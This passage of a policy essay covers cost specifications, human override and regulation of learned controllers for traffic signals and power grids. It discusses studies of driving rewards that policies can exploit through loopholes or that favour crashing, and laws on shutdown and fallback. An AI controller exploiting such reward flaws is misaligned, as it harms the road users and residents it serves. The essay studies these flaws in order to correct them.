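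The answer depends on the data as well as the unit. A detector in the road can sense the bus but cannot count its passengers, so the city would probably use an average. The two costs are equal when the bus carries 26 passengers. Late in the evening it may carry five, and a controller still set to 40 would delay 26 people in cars for them. An outsider needs to know where the figure of 40 came from and whether it changes with the time of day. Neither version counts pedestrians.

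### Errors in published driving rewards

Professional designers of cost functions also make serious mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail, usually after writing to their authors, and applied eight checks. The papers use rewards rather than costs, so a higher total is better.

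| Problem to check for | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a manner of driving, mixed with rewards for results | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| A worse outcome with a higher score than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards score a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 rewards requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A racing car always keeps to the middle of the track, at the expense of its time |
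| Missing outcomes | For example, passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | For example, repair costs inside a crash penalty and again as a separate term |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

The comparison between a crash and a parked car needs only arithmetic. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre drive earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway leaves a total of −50. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability $p$ of a successful drive satisfies

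$$0=100\,p-50\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p=1/3$, or one successful drive for every two crashes. That is one crash every 10 kilometres, and the reward would favour any car that does better than this over one that stays parked. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the engineers would have to set the total for a crash at about −10 million. Few people would write down such a number by instinct.

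A grid operator could apply the same test. If a precaution costs €1,000 and a blackout is set at €1 million in the cost function, the controller will skip the precaution whenever the risk of a blackout is below 0.1%. Running just under that risk for eight windy quarter-hours a day could mean about three blackouts a year. Anyone could do this calculation from the two published figures, and the town's residents would surely want to see the result.

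Hints about how to drive, known as reward shaping, are common because a car that earns points only at its destination learns slowly. But a penalty for changing lanes, one of the hints in these papers, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Safer methods exist. In one of them, engineers give every state a number $\Phi$, such as minus the distance to the destination, and reward the change in it at each step. Without discounting, the hints over a whole run add up to

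$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

so a car cannot collect points by driving in circles. None of the eight papers with clear shaping in the detailed group separated the hints from the real goal.

These were research prototypes, and one was for a racing video game, so the results do not show how companies write cost functions for cars on public roads. Some researchers also defend mild crash penalties, because a controller penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start training with a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the controller improves. That seems right, but it means a specification has to include the penalty used at the end of training.

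The finding most relevant to publication is that only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues suspect that missing details correlate with badly designed rewards, but they did not test this. Writing these details down in full may help designers notice mistakes, even if no outsider reads them.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. It describes some of these checks as impractical to do by hand, because nobody can think through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving, and suggests using programs that generate critical scenarios automatically.

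### Missing costs and wrong predictions

Reading a cost specification reveals only some of the faults that make a controller dangerous. Wang and colleagues review systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions. They distinguish an omitted objective, where a hazard appears nowhere in the reward, cost or constraints, from an underestimated cost, where the hazard is included but the system predicts that it will be smaller than it is.

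A specification for the wind power line with no term or limit for overloads would omit an objective, and a careful reader could find the omission in minutes. If the specification penalizes overloads heavily but the controller predicts a flow of 95 megawatts when the true flow will be 110, the controller waits and the line overloads, even though the published document contains no mistake. Rewriting the cost function would not help, because the fault is in the prediction.

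Publishing a cost specification is therefore a good way to correct omissions, but it does little about bad predictions, which only tests and operating records can reveal. After an accident caused by a missing cost term, an operator who blames "the AI" may buy a more accurate model and still leave harm to the same people out of the specification.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a document for recording what a system optimises and how that changes. It has six sections:

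1. System details name the organisation responsible, the dates on which the reward applies, a contact and any related research.
2. Optimisation intent explains the goal and why a learned system is better than a fixed rule. It lists the measures inside the reward, others that overseers should watch, and known ways in which similar systems have exploited their rewards.
3. The institutional interface covers the agencies whose work the system takes over, the other people it affects, the explanations it offers and how somebody can contest a decision.
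4. Implementation gives the reward formula and the reason for its scaling, along with the observations, measurements, algorithm, data flow, limitations and any engineering tricks that strongly affect performance.
5. Evaluation describes the tests, how far their results apply to real use, and the standards that the system must meet.
6. System maintenance sets a date for the next review, lists events that would bring it forward, and keeps a log of changes and the reasons for them.

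An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the idea as documentation to complete before deployment, alongside existing documents about data and models. The later version places more emphasis on the log of changes. This suits infrastructure, where drivers and power companies adapt to a controller and assumptions about their behavior may become false within months.

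The format covers more than a cost specification, including who can complain and what would trigger a review. But a company could answer most of the questions in general terms, and the format does not require every number. A regulator who adopted it would need to explicitly require the formula, the weights and the units.

One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical deployment on a motorway near Oakland, California. A central controller advises connected driverless cars how to drive so that they break up waves of stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at time $t$ is

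$$r(t)=\lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert-\lVert v_{\text{des}}-v(t)\rVert-\alpha\sum_i\max\big[h_{\max}-h_i(t),\,0\big].$$

Here $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of the traffic and $v(t)$ is its actual speed. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, subtracts points whenever the gap $h_i$ between connected car $i$ and the vehicle ahead is smaller than $h_{\max}$. The formula contains no penalty for a collision. A collision ends the simulated run, so the controller loses the points it would have earned in the remaining time.

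That works only while continuing the run is expected to add points. In dense, slow traffic the gaps are small, and if $\alpha$ is large enough, $r(t)$ is negative at every step. Ending the run early would then improve the total, so the formula would reward a crash. A reader can see this danger from the formula and, given $\alpha$ and $h_{\max}$, can work out the traffic density at which it begins.

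The example also contains an error that shows the value of stating the horizon in full. It describes runs of 3,600 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, but gives the total as 1,800 steps instead of 18,000. If the software used 1,800, each run covered six minutes of traffic rather than an hour. In the imagined change log, the team lengthens the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres after consulting the state's transport department, and later entries deal with complaints and new measures for overseers.

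Gilbert and colleagues also completed a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, with help from its designers. It records that Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the system, and that the design team had not specified any event that would prompt a review. Even a partly empty report can be useful, since a regulator can ask about the gaps. The other examples cover a game-playing program and film recommendations. There is little sign that operators of power grids or traffic signals have adopted the format, so its value for infrastructure is still a reasonable guess.

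### Penalties in Australia's electricity market

Power market operators have more practical experience of publishing cost specifications. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs a program that calculates how much each power station should produce. The program is an optimiser rather than a learned controller, but it also needs a rule for what to sacrifice when it cannot meet every limit.

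AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) lists a penalty for breaking each type of constraint. Each factor is a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price that electricity can reach. According to AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, the cap is A$23,200 per megawatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2027. The 2024 factors then give these penalties:

| Constraint | Factor | Penalty per megawatt-hour |
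|---|---|---|
| Limits that protect equipment after a fault | 360 | A$8,352,000 |
| Meeting customers' demand | 150 | A$3,480,000 |
| Stability limits for secure operation | 35 | A$812,000 |
| Thermal limits for secure operation | 30 | A$696,000 |
| Reserves that steady the frequency within one second | 9 | A$208,800 |

The program breaks the constraints with the lowest assigned costs first, just as the controller in the feeder example first cut the district with the lower assigned cost. Readers can therefore tell that in a crisis, Australia's grid would normally run with less protection against the next fault before it cut off customers, and it would cut off customers before it exceeded the limits that protect equipment.

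The schedule includes reasons that outsiders can check. Five services that raise the grid's frequency when it falls have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 37. AEMO wanted the program to give up all five services at four power stations before it disconnected anyone. Four times 37 is 148, so a factor of 150 for meeting demand is just high enough.

Another reason is harder to follow. If a power station does not follow instructions, AEMO adds a constraint that fixes it at its present output. The old factor for this constraint was 360. In one situation the program broke it to avoid breaking two others, whose factors of 440 and 70 added up to 510. AEMO raised the factor to 1,160 to prevent this, but it also raised the other two to 1,155 and 370. Their total is now 1,525, which is still more than 1,160, so the published explanation does not show why the increase is enough. AEMO may have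 a good answer, but nobody outside it could have raised the question without the published figures.

The schedule's formula for the cost of a violation omits the length of the interval. It gives the cost in dollars as the factor times the price cap times the number of megawatts, but dollars per megawatt-hour times megawatts gives dollars per hour. The omission does not affect the order of the penalties, but it would confuse anyone who tried to reproduce a day's total.

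AEMO has continued to publish the penalties as they change. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice of 16 September 2025 about changes due three days later, including a factor of 3 for a new constraint on minimum system load. AEMO's *Congestion information resource* includes a version of the schedule dated 2 December 2025, so some of the 2024 factors may have changed.

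In Western Australia, which has a separate market, the rules let AEMO change its dispatch algorithm urgently to keep the system secure, but it must publish each change and the reason for it. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists a penalty adjustment that took effect on 4 December 2025. AEMO must also report every quarter how many constraints of each type its program relaxed, as it did for the second quarter of 2025. These reports are valuable because readers can compare the stated priorities with the constraints the program relaxed.

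Australia's example is good evidence that an operator can publish detailed penalties for a working grid and keep them up to date, but weaker evidence that publication would benefit residents near a learned traffic controller. Companies that sell electricity have money at stake and employ people to read such schedules, while a neighbourhood association may have neither the time nor the expertise to do so.

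### Gaming

People who know a controller's costs can exploit them. Suppose only one power station can relieve the overloaded wind line. Its extra production costs €200, but the owner reads that the controller is set to pay up to €1,000 to avoid an overload, and asks for €990. The controller accepts, and the town's customers pay the extra cost.

Secrecy would not protect them for long. The owner could change the price each day and see whether the controller accepts it. If the threshold lay between €0 and €1,000 and conditions were similar each day, the owner could find it to within €8 in seven tries by halving the range each time. A smaller competitor who bids less often would not learn the threshold, so secrecy mainly favours whoever trades most.

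A price cap is a better defence. Australia's cap stops a power station from bidding anywhere near the penalty for an overload, which is 30 times the cap. AEMO sets most penalties above the cap so that the program uses all available generation before it breaks a constraint. Knowing the exact penalty therefore gives an ordinary bidder little advantage, though a bidder who knows that nobody else can relieve the overload may still bid the full cap.

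Payment rules can be a bigger weakness than penalties. If the controller pays the wind farm to reduce its planned output, its owner can announce more output than it intends to produce and collect money for the difference. Hiding the cost function would not prevent this. The operator has to verify the plan or change the rule. Independent economists are more likely to warn about such a flaw if they can read the rule before it comes into force.

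Gaming is still a serious objection where one seller faces an automatic buyer and no price cap applies. There, the operator could publish the formula and the order of priorities immediately, give the exact values to the regulator, and publish those values after a year. The risk of gaming is smaller on the roads. A coach company might send empty coaches through a junction that credits each with 40 passengers, but the city could require passenger counts before granting priority.

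### Security and trade secrets

An attacker could also use a cost specification. Someone who can falsify sensor readings would benefit from knowing which reading makes a controller cut a feeder. A list of feeders with their weights might reveal which one supplies a military base or a hospital.

Most of this risk comes from details about particular sites, which a public version can leave out. It could state that feeders serving hospitals have ten times the normal weight without naming those feeders, and the regulator could check the full list. Passwords, network addresses and known software faults don't belong in a cost specification anyway. AEMO's public material on congestion covers much more than penalties, including worked examples based on real limits of the power system. Australia evidently considers that risk acceptable, although another country whose grid is under attack might reasonably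 decide otherwise.

Companies may object that their cost specifications are trade secrets, as Waymo did about the number of its stalled cars. The objection has some merit for cost weights, because a company may spend months setting them by the trial and error that Knox and colleagues describe, and a competitor could copy the result.

Separating goals from hints would settle much of this dispute. The weight given to a minute of a pedestrian's time relative to a driver's is public policy, and a company that sells signal control to a city has a weak claim to keep it secret. The hints that speed up learning are closer to a manufacturing method. A company could keep them confidential if it added them in a way that leaves the controller's best policy unchanged, which an independent auditor could confirm. If the hints change that policy, they are part of the controller's goal, and the published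 specification should include them.

### Documents that nobody reads

Few residents would read a 36-page specification like AEMO's. Even McArdle, who runs a company that develops software for understanding the electricity market, apologised to readers that his post about the September changes might seem cryptic. A city could publish everything and leave its residents no better informed, and officials might then treat the lack of complaints as approval.

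A document can be useful without many readers, however. McArdle read the notice and passed it on, and a disability organisation or a local newspaper needs only one person who can do the same. The city can make that person's work easier by adding a page of worked examples, such as a bus with 40 passengers against 20 cars, or six children at a crossing against a full main road, with the controller's choice in each case. Residents can judge those choices without any mathematics. Engineers should produce the examples by running the controller, because a summary written by the communications department could easily be wrong.

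### When the controller does not follow its costs

A trained policy may not minimise the cost its developers wrote down. Training can stop too early, settle on a poor habit or leave out important situations. Knox and colleagues studied driving papers in detail, and most of those with clear reward shaping did not report the total reward of their trained policies. Readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from a bad reward or from a policy that had failed to optimise a good one. AEMO's program is less prone to this problem because it searches for the lowest-cost solution each time.

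This objection is correct, so a cost specification can't be treated as a description of what a controller will do. But comparing the specification with the controller's logs can reveal the failure. Suppose the published cost counts each person's delay, and the logs show the controller holding a bus with 40 passengers to let 20 cars through. It chose a cost of 1,200 person-seconds over one of 780. Unless holding the bus was expected to reduce later delays, the fault lies in the training or the data. If the controller instead lets the bus go and residents complain about engine noise at night, it is doing what its developers asked, and the cost function needs a term for noise.

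An operator could make this comparison routine by using the published specification to calculate the cost of each week's operation and the estimated cost of the old fixed-time plan in the same traffic. There is no good reason to keep a controller in charge if it does worse than the old plan by its own measure. Without the specification, outsiders would have to rely on whichever measure the company chose each week.

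### Publishing the policy itself

An operator could instead publish the policy, which determines what the controller does. For a neural network, the policy is a long list of numbers. One of the signal controllers in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* stores about 1,400, and nobody could read them and judge how it treats a side street.

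The researchers, Xie, Zhang and colleagues, therefore look for a short formula that behaves in a similar way. They record the trained controller's decisions in a simulator, and a language model proposes formulas that give every signal phase a score. A phase is a set of movements that can have a green light together. The software rejects or repairs formulas that break basic rules, for example by lowering a phase's score when more traffic is waiting for it. It then adjusts each formula to match the recorded decisions and keeps those that do best on a combination of agreement and travel time. The score of phase $p$ is

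$$U_p=f(x_p)+\beta_p,$$

where $x_p$ contains the traffic measurements for that phase, $f$ is the formula shared by all junctions, and $\beta_p$ is a fixed bonus or handicap at one junction. The phase with the highest score gets the green light.

At one junction in Hangzhou, the resulting formula gives priority to movements with long queues and little traffic on the road ahead, with a small bonus for keeping the current phase. It made the same choice as the trained controller 93% of the time and produced slightly shorter journeys. This is an unusually good case. Over 35 combinations of road network and traffic, with a separate formula for each, the averages were:

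| Trained controller | Agreement with its formula | Travel time under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% shorter |
| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% shorter |
| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% shorter |
| EcoLight, which keeps the current phase or moves to the next | 84% | 18.1% longer |
| EcoLight, with a formula that can choose any phase | 48% | 22.7% shorter |
| TinyLight | 64% | 8.4% longer |

When one formula covered several networks, agreement fell to between 40% and 82%. The travel times also vary widely. CoLight's formulas did at least as well as the original in only 17 of the 35 cases, so a few large improvements must account for much of the average. All the results come from one simulator.

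The formulas that matched EcoLight's decisions 84% of the time made journeys much longer than EcoLight did, because small errors in when to switch added up. A formula that disagrees with the controller this often explains it poorly, and a city that published the formula while running the neural network would mislead its residents.

It would be better to use the formula itself to control the lights. It needs about a dozen stored numbers, compared with 1,400 for FRAP's network, and the city would then be publishing the exact rule that controls the lights. For most of the trained controllers, switching to the formula would add little or nothing to average travel time, at least in simulation. It is unknown whether the method would work for a grid controller with thousands of possible switching actions.

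A readable policy doesn't explain why somebody chose it. At the Hangzhou junction, two phases have a bonus of 0.42 and another has a handicap of 0.34, so traffic waiting for the handicapped phase needs a formula score 0.76 higher to get a green light before the other two. These numbers were calibrated to copy the trained controller, which had learned from its own reward. People who wait at that light could find the handicap in the published policy, but they would need the cost specification to learn whether anyone intended it.

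## What laws and official guidance require

The public can read the cost specification of a traffic light's controller only if the operator chooses to publish it or a law requires publication. Most laws and official guidance on AI in infrastructure focus on override and risk assessment rather than publication. The European Union has the most detailed law, but its main duties for infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, a Montana bill originally required a way to return infrastructure to human control, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

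### Which controllers the European AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first.

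The program that sent search drones to some flooded districts but not another could fall under the emergency entry, because it sets priorities for a rescue service. Whether grid and traffic controllers are covered depends on what counts as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that definition in July. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. It has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Under the regulation's recitals (introductory notes), the provider determines this purpose, and performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation do not count as safety functions on their own.

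Suppose a city buys a learned signal controller to reduce delay. Because its purpose is efficiency, it is high-risk only if its failure would endanger somebody. The vendor could argue that a failure would endanger nobody, because the conflict monitor stops crossing roads from both getting a green light and the fixed-time plan can take over. But the controller beside the school endangered children while doing what it had learned, and it is debatable whether that counts as a malfunction. The vendor could therefore classify its controller as an efficiency tool and avoid the high-risk duties.

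A recital in the 2024 Act describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Under that reading, a shield that used machine learning would be high-risk, while the learned controller it restrains might not be. That would be strange, since the controller chooses the actions that make a shield necessary. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a regulator could still decide that a grid controller is a safety component because its failure could black out a town.

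*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 amendments, describes related changes to Article 6, which sets the rules for classification. AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because of that exception, the law can still cover learned controllers. The guide presents this as the Act's first definition of a safety component, but the 2024 text already had one.

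Another exemption may cover systems that only advise people. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider must document that judgement before selling the system, and national authorities can request the document. A tool that prepares switching plans for operators might qualify, although operators can choose only among the plans it offers.

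The AI Act leaves driverless cars and drones mostly to the laws for vehicles and aircraft. The European Union expects these laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". Aviation law could therefore govern a rescue service's drones while the AI Act governs the program that assigns them to districts.

### What the Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to trusting it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

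These articles cover much of what a human override needs, including information, authority and a way to give the command. They set no time limit for an override and no rule for handing control back. The "safe state" refers to the AI system, and a grid controller can halt safely while the line it was managing continues to overheat. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve robustness, but does not require them. A provider could therefore supply a well-designed stop button and still leave the deployer without a tested fallback.

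Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, adopt countermeasures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Setting them in advance stops a provider from choosing thresholds that it already knows its controller meets.

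However, the provider assesses the system for its intended purpose, and may know nothing about a particular substation where one line feeds a hospital. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer and how staff will oversee the system. This assessment would help to fill the gap, but the article exempts the infrastructure entry in Annex III. An electricity company therefore does not have to make one for its grid controller, although a public ambulance service has to make one for its dispatch program.

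Infrastructure companies have safety duties under other laws, which may explain the exemption. But those duties usually concern reliable supply, and a controller can keep the total loss of power low while repeatedly cutting off the same district. Companies could have identified that problem in an Article 27 assessment.

The Act also limits what the public can learn about AI systems used in infrastructure. Providers register most Annex III systems in a European database, much of which is public, but they register infrastructure systems only at national level. The technical documentation for every high-risk system must explain what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. This explanation is close to a cost specification, but the provider keeps it for the authorities and does not have to publish it.

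Outsiders may be able to use this document indirectly. Under the 2026 amendments, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, if they need it for their work. For example, a disability organisation could complain to an equality body about waiting times at a crossing, and the equality body could then find out whether the controller's cost function includes pedestrians. This is better than secrecy, but it works only after somebody suspects a problem, and the people at the crossing would still not see the cost function's weights.

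### When the European duties apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying to infrastructure on 2 August 2026.

| System | Date of application |
|---|---|
| New systems for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure and emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
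| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

According to the European Union, the delay occurred because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise compliance were late. Until the standards are finished, a provider can hardly prove that its controller meets them.

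The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. If a provider sells or installs one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. For example, a vendor that installs its first learned substation controller in November 2027 could sell 500 more to private grid companies over the next ten years, and none of them would have to comply. A city that bought a traffic controller under the same conditions would have until August 2030 to meet the requirements.

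This exception is especially important for learned controllers because retraining can produce a policy that behaves very differently, even if the software, sensors and training method stay the same. The recital on older systems refers to changes in "design" and does not mention retraining, so providers could argue that a controller with a new policy is still the old model. Regulators could prevent this by treating a new cost function, or a retrained policy that fails the original tests, as a significant change.

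### How Montana removed its shutdown requirement

Montana came close to passing a much shorter and more direct rule. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) began as Senate Bill 212, which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers. It also contained three duties for anyone using an AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility:

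- They had to be able to disable the system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
- When carrying out a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause.
- They had to adopt and test a risk management policy with a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI system, and review the policy every year.

The last duty is more specific about fallbacks than anything in Article 14. An operator would have needed a tested policy for keeping the facility running without the controller, although the bill did not specify how often to test it or what the tests had to involve. "Reasonable" is vague, but it could have been applied differently to different kinds of infrastructure. In the substation example, a crew needed line C disconnected within 35 minutes, so a procedure that took an hour to restore human control would have been hard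 to call reasonable.

The version the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a risk management policy, which the operator develops "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable, and the operator must consider a recognised framework when writing it, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act sets no deadline for writing the policy and does not require anyone to test it. A company could put a learned controller in charge of a substation in March, write its policy in October and still comply.

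The enacted duty also applies to fewer systems. It covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. Like the European exemption, it excludes systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The original bill could have covered a minor program adjusting one pump, so there was a case for narrowing it. But legislators could have limited the duty to important systems and still required a tested fallback.

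MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes the removal of the shutdown requirement but gives no reason for it. It quotes Zolnikov's broader view that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and making things unfair to business. That view is consistent with removing the requirement but does not establish why legislators did so. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately.

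The title on the last page of the enrolled bill still has the old wording beside the new, and reads "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy". The act also refers to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, which is presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeats the error, so operators who follow the number in the law will look for the wrong document.

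A less visible amendment, to the act's limits on state and local government, could matter more. The act allows these governments to restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down an AI system and restore human control as one of those interests. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana city could still argue, without that explicit support, that an override is necessary for a privately owned controller.

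Other states with related measures have mostly focused on the right to compute. According to MultiState, Arizona enacted a law in April 2025 that stops local governments from restricting individuals' use of computing power at home. A proposed constitutional amendment in New Hampshire had made less progress by then. Neither is evidence that Montana's original shutdown requirement had spread. California's orders to driverless cars are closer in purpose to that requirement, since they let officials intervene during an emergency.

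### Guidance from nine agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote it with the other seven. The guidance is voluntary, but it gives operators more practical instructions than either the AI Act or Montana's law. Its definition of safety covers systems that control dams and road traffic as well as factories.

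The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of infrastructure when no human is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in equipment state to determine when a person must intervene. For the substation controller, a request to open the busbar coupler would be a sensible point for intervention.

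The guidance does not completely ban automatic action. It describes small trained models in local controllers that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, tasks that may leave no time for approval. It would still discourage an operator from letting a new controller run a whole region unsupervised. Operators must decide how much control is too much, so two companies could follow the same advice and reach very different arrangements.

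The guidance is firmer about fallbacks. Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which they stop using the AI system. The agencies also want operators to add the new ways AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

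The guidance does not supply numerical thresholds, and could not do so for every kind of infrastructure, so engineers have to choose them carefully. Suppose they switch the wind power line to rule-based dispatch if the controller's predicted flow is wrong by more than 5 megawatts for three quarter-hours in a row. This would detect a model that no longer matches the grid, but it takes up to 45 minutes. If wind pushes the flow from 90 to 110 megawatts in ten minutes, the line will be overloaded long before the threshold triggers. The engineers therefore need a second threshold on the measured flow, low enough to leave the power station its 20 minutes.

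The agencies list the loss of manual skills as a risk, because a fallback to manual operation depends on people who can still do the work. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. They also advise operators to negotiate contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over disabling them. This matters because a vendor may add AI to a device the operator already depends on, and the operator can't override the AI without a way to switch it off.

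The guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". That is a good reason for companies to provide staff, training and working equipment, but it would be unfair to use it against a shift operator who received no warning or whose command path had failed. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are responsible only for what they had the power and knowledge to prevent.

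The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They expect these models to work mainly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the equipment. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, which weakens the reliability argument. The agencies also point out that the models' reasoning is hard to inspect and that their answers can vary for the same input. These problems would still make it hard for an operator to prove that a language model would open a breaker every time.

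Under the guidance, operators should consider before deploying AI whether an established technology would do the job, a question that vendors have little reason to raise. If AI is still the best choice, operators should test it on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. This is close to the staged testing that suits a learned controller, although the agencies do not specify how much evidence is enough at each stage.

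The worked example is less convincing. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example lists is that faulty predictions could lead staff to replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the program could miss a failure, and that staff who trusted it might cancel an inspection that would have found the fault. Anyone copying the example for a grid controller would need to search for hazards much more thoroughly.

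The guidance does not require cost specifications to be published, and it gives operators some reasons to be cautious about publishing them. It advises operators to protect network diagrams, operating sequences and safety information because attackers could use them. A full cost specification would include some of that information, and the agencies do not discuss publishing a version without site-specific details. Their transparency recommendations mainly concern what vendors reveal to operators and what operators can reconstruct from logs.

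### American guidance still in preparation

NIST is preparing guidance that could eventually fill some of these gaps. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, outlines a version of NIST's AI risk management framework for critical infrastructure. This version would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

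The note emphasises predictable behaviour, rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system keeps running at a reduced level instead of failing completely. Its examples include robots and vehicles with fail-safe controllers, and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors as conditions worsen. The fail-safe controllers resemble the trusted controller in the Simplex design.

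These measures do not replace a human override. A fail-safe controller responds to conditions that engineers anticipated, and it would have had no information about the damaged insulator on line C. The concept note mentions human-in-the-loop oversight in an example about monitoring compliance, but it does not propose a general way for operators to take over or the publication of cost functions. Sheh and Stanley invited comments on missing guidance, so operators and residents could reasonably have requested both.

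NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, a page updated on 30 September 2026, invites comments on a separate framework for testing AI but lists no draft of the infrastructure profile. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting under an executive order issued the day before, so later documents may use it instead of "AI". Even a voluntary profile could have legal effects. Montana's operators must consider the latest version of NIST's framework or another recognised one, so a strong section on overrides in the profile would give them a standard that the state's law no longer contains.

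New York's utility regulator has started with a more basic step by ordering utilities in September 2026 to inventory their uses of AI. An inventory does not by itself make any controller safer, but a regulator needs to know that a system exists before asking for its override procedure. The regulator could make the next inventory more useful by asking whether each system advises people or acts by itself, what the fallback is and when staff last tested it.

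In *Load-Bearing*, a policy paper the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also focus on the need for rules that apply before installation. They argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people are learning to manage the risks, and compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse a decision.

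The case for acting early is persuasive for override channels. A utility can require a separate command path while writing a contract, but adding one later may mean replacing equipment across hundreds of substations. The same reasoning counts against Montana's choice to let operators write their policies after deployment. It applies less to cost specifications, which a company can publish at any time if it has kept good records.

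### How the instruments compare

The table includes one older grid rule, NERC's requirement that power companies follow a transmission operator's instructions, because it already gives people authority over equipment that a learned controller might run.

| Instrument | Whom it binds, and when | Override | Assessment before deployment | Publication of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, infrastructure | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Required, including a way to stop the system | Required of the provider; no fundamental rights assessment | Not required; national registration |
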